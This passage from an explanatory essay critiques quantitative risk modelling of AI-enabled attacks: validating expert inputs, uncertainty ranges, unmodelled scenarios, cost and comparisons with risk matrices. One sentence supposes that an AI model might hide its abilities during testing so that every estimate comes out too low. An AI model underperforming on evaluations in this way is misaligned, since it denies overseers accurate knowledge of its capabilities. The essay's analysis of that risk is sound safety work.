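A risk model can have no internal errors and still rely on inputs that nobody has checked. Murray and colleagues tested some of their inputs by giving an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. The test was clever, but it involved only one person, in a field with plenty of data. It shows that he could spot planted errors, but it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

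As better checks, they propose that researchers publish predictions before a trial that measures how much AI helps attackers, and that security firms watch for the surge in ransomware that the cyber model predicts. Only the second factor of E can be checked in a similar way, because nobody can run a trial to measure how many people want to kill 200,000 others.

This matters most when the untestable factor is also the most uncertain. Suppose the company's estimate of attempts could be off by a factor of ten either way, and its estimates of the other two factors still by a factor of three. E's range would then extend 16-fold on each side of the central estimate. Perfect laboratory results and perfect knowledge of how often attacks succeed would narrow that range only to tenfold on each side.

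A result such as "0.39%" can also look more exact than it is. The figure depends on how wide the assessors made the ranges, which is a guess about their own ignorance:

| 90% range of each factor | 90% range for E | Mean | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 0.2% | 0.2% | $4 billion |
| twofold either way | 0.06% to 0.7% | 0.26% | $5.2 billion |
| threefold either way | 0.03% to 1.3% | 0.39% | $7.8 billion |
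| fivefold either way | 0.01% to 3.2% | about 0.8% | about $16 billion |

The central estimate is the same in every row, but the expected loss quadruples from top to bottom. The company should publish the range and the assumption behind it, and treat the mean as accurate to about one significant digit at best. A green cell avoids false precision only by being vague, and anyone using it to set a budget still has to invent a number.

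### Missing scenarios

Nine scenarios can't cover everything that criminals might do. SaferAI's researchers classified cyberattacks by attacker, target and method, which gave 560 combinations. They narrowed these down partly by favouring attacks that were common in the past. They justify this for a 12-month horizon because entirely new kinds of attack are probably a small share of the total over that period. That argument doesn't work for E, because every version of E would be new.

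Engineers can add a "leak", an extra probability for the routes that the model doesn't describe. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. If the company thought that unmodelled routes added another 0.1% a year, E's central estimate would rise to 0.3%. The 0.1% would be a guess, but almost certainly a better one than zero.

The cyber models also leave out improved defences and assume attackers can use all of the AI model's abilities. Both choices raise the estimates, while the missing scenarios and limited treatment of extreme losses lower them. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the totals could be too high or too low.

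Errors can affect every scenario at once. If testers underestimated an AI model's abilities, perhaps because it hid them, every factor that depends on its benchmark scores would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility, if included, would outweigh every other source of uncertainty. Including it would shift the answer in E from the independent column towards the correlated one.

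### Cost, and the missing comparison

The ransomware scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, each with a range and reasons. That took up to a month of part-time work. SaferAI's researchers approached 43 specialists and nine agreed. At the same pace, estimating all nine scenarios would have taken each expert up to nine months.

AI-made estimates would greatly reduce the cost, but they were least reliable for quantities, and the quantity in E is the number of attempts. A developer would also be in the awkward position of using an AI model to help estimate the danger of AI models. Modelling only the risk that dominates the register would be a simpler way to limit the cost. A three-factor model of E needs nine numbers (a low, middle and high value for each factor), not many more than the team already needs for a well-documented cell.

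*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and finds that all five fields combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that apply whatever the estimate is. The company could do the same by keeping its capability threshold for E and using the risk model to decide how much to spend on safeguards. It could then never drop the safeguards because of a low estimate.

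No one knows whether any of this leads to better decisions than a matrix does. The December 2025 papers compare human estimates with AI-made ones, but they don't compare the decisions of managers who saw a risk model with those of managers who saw a grid. Their best argument is that nuclear power and aviation moved from qualitative to quantitative assessment and became much safer. Those industries also gained better equipment, stricter regulators and decades of accident reports over the same period, so the change of method can't explain all of the improvement.

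The company could test fairly cheaply whether managers act on the numbers. It could give half of them the coloured register and the other half the ranges, ask both groups to divide the same safety budget among the five risks, and compare the expected loss that each group's choices remove. The score would still depend on the company's own estimates, but for A, B and C the company could later check the choices against real claims and leaks.
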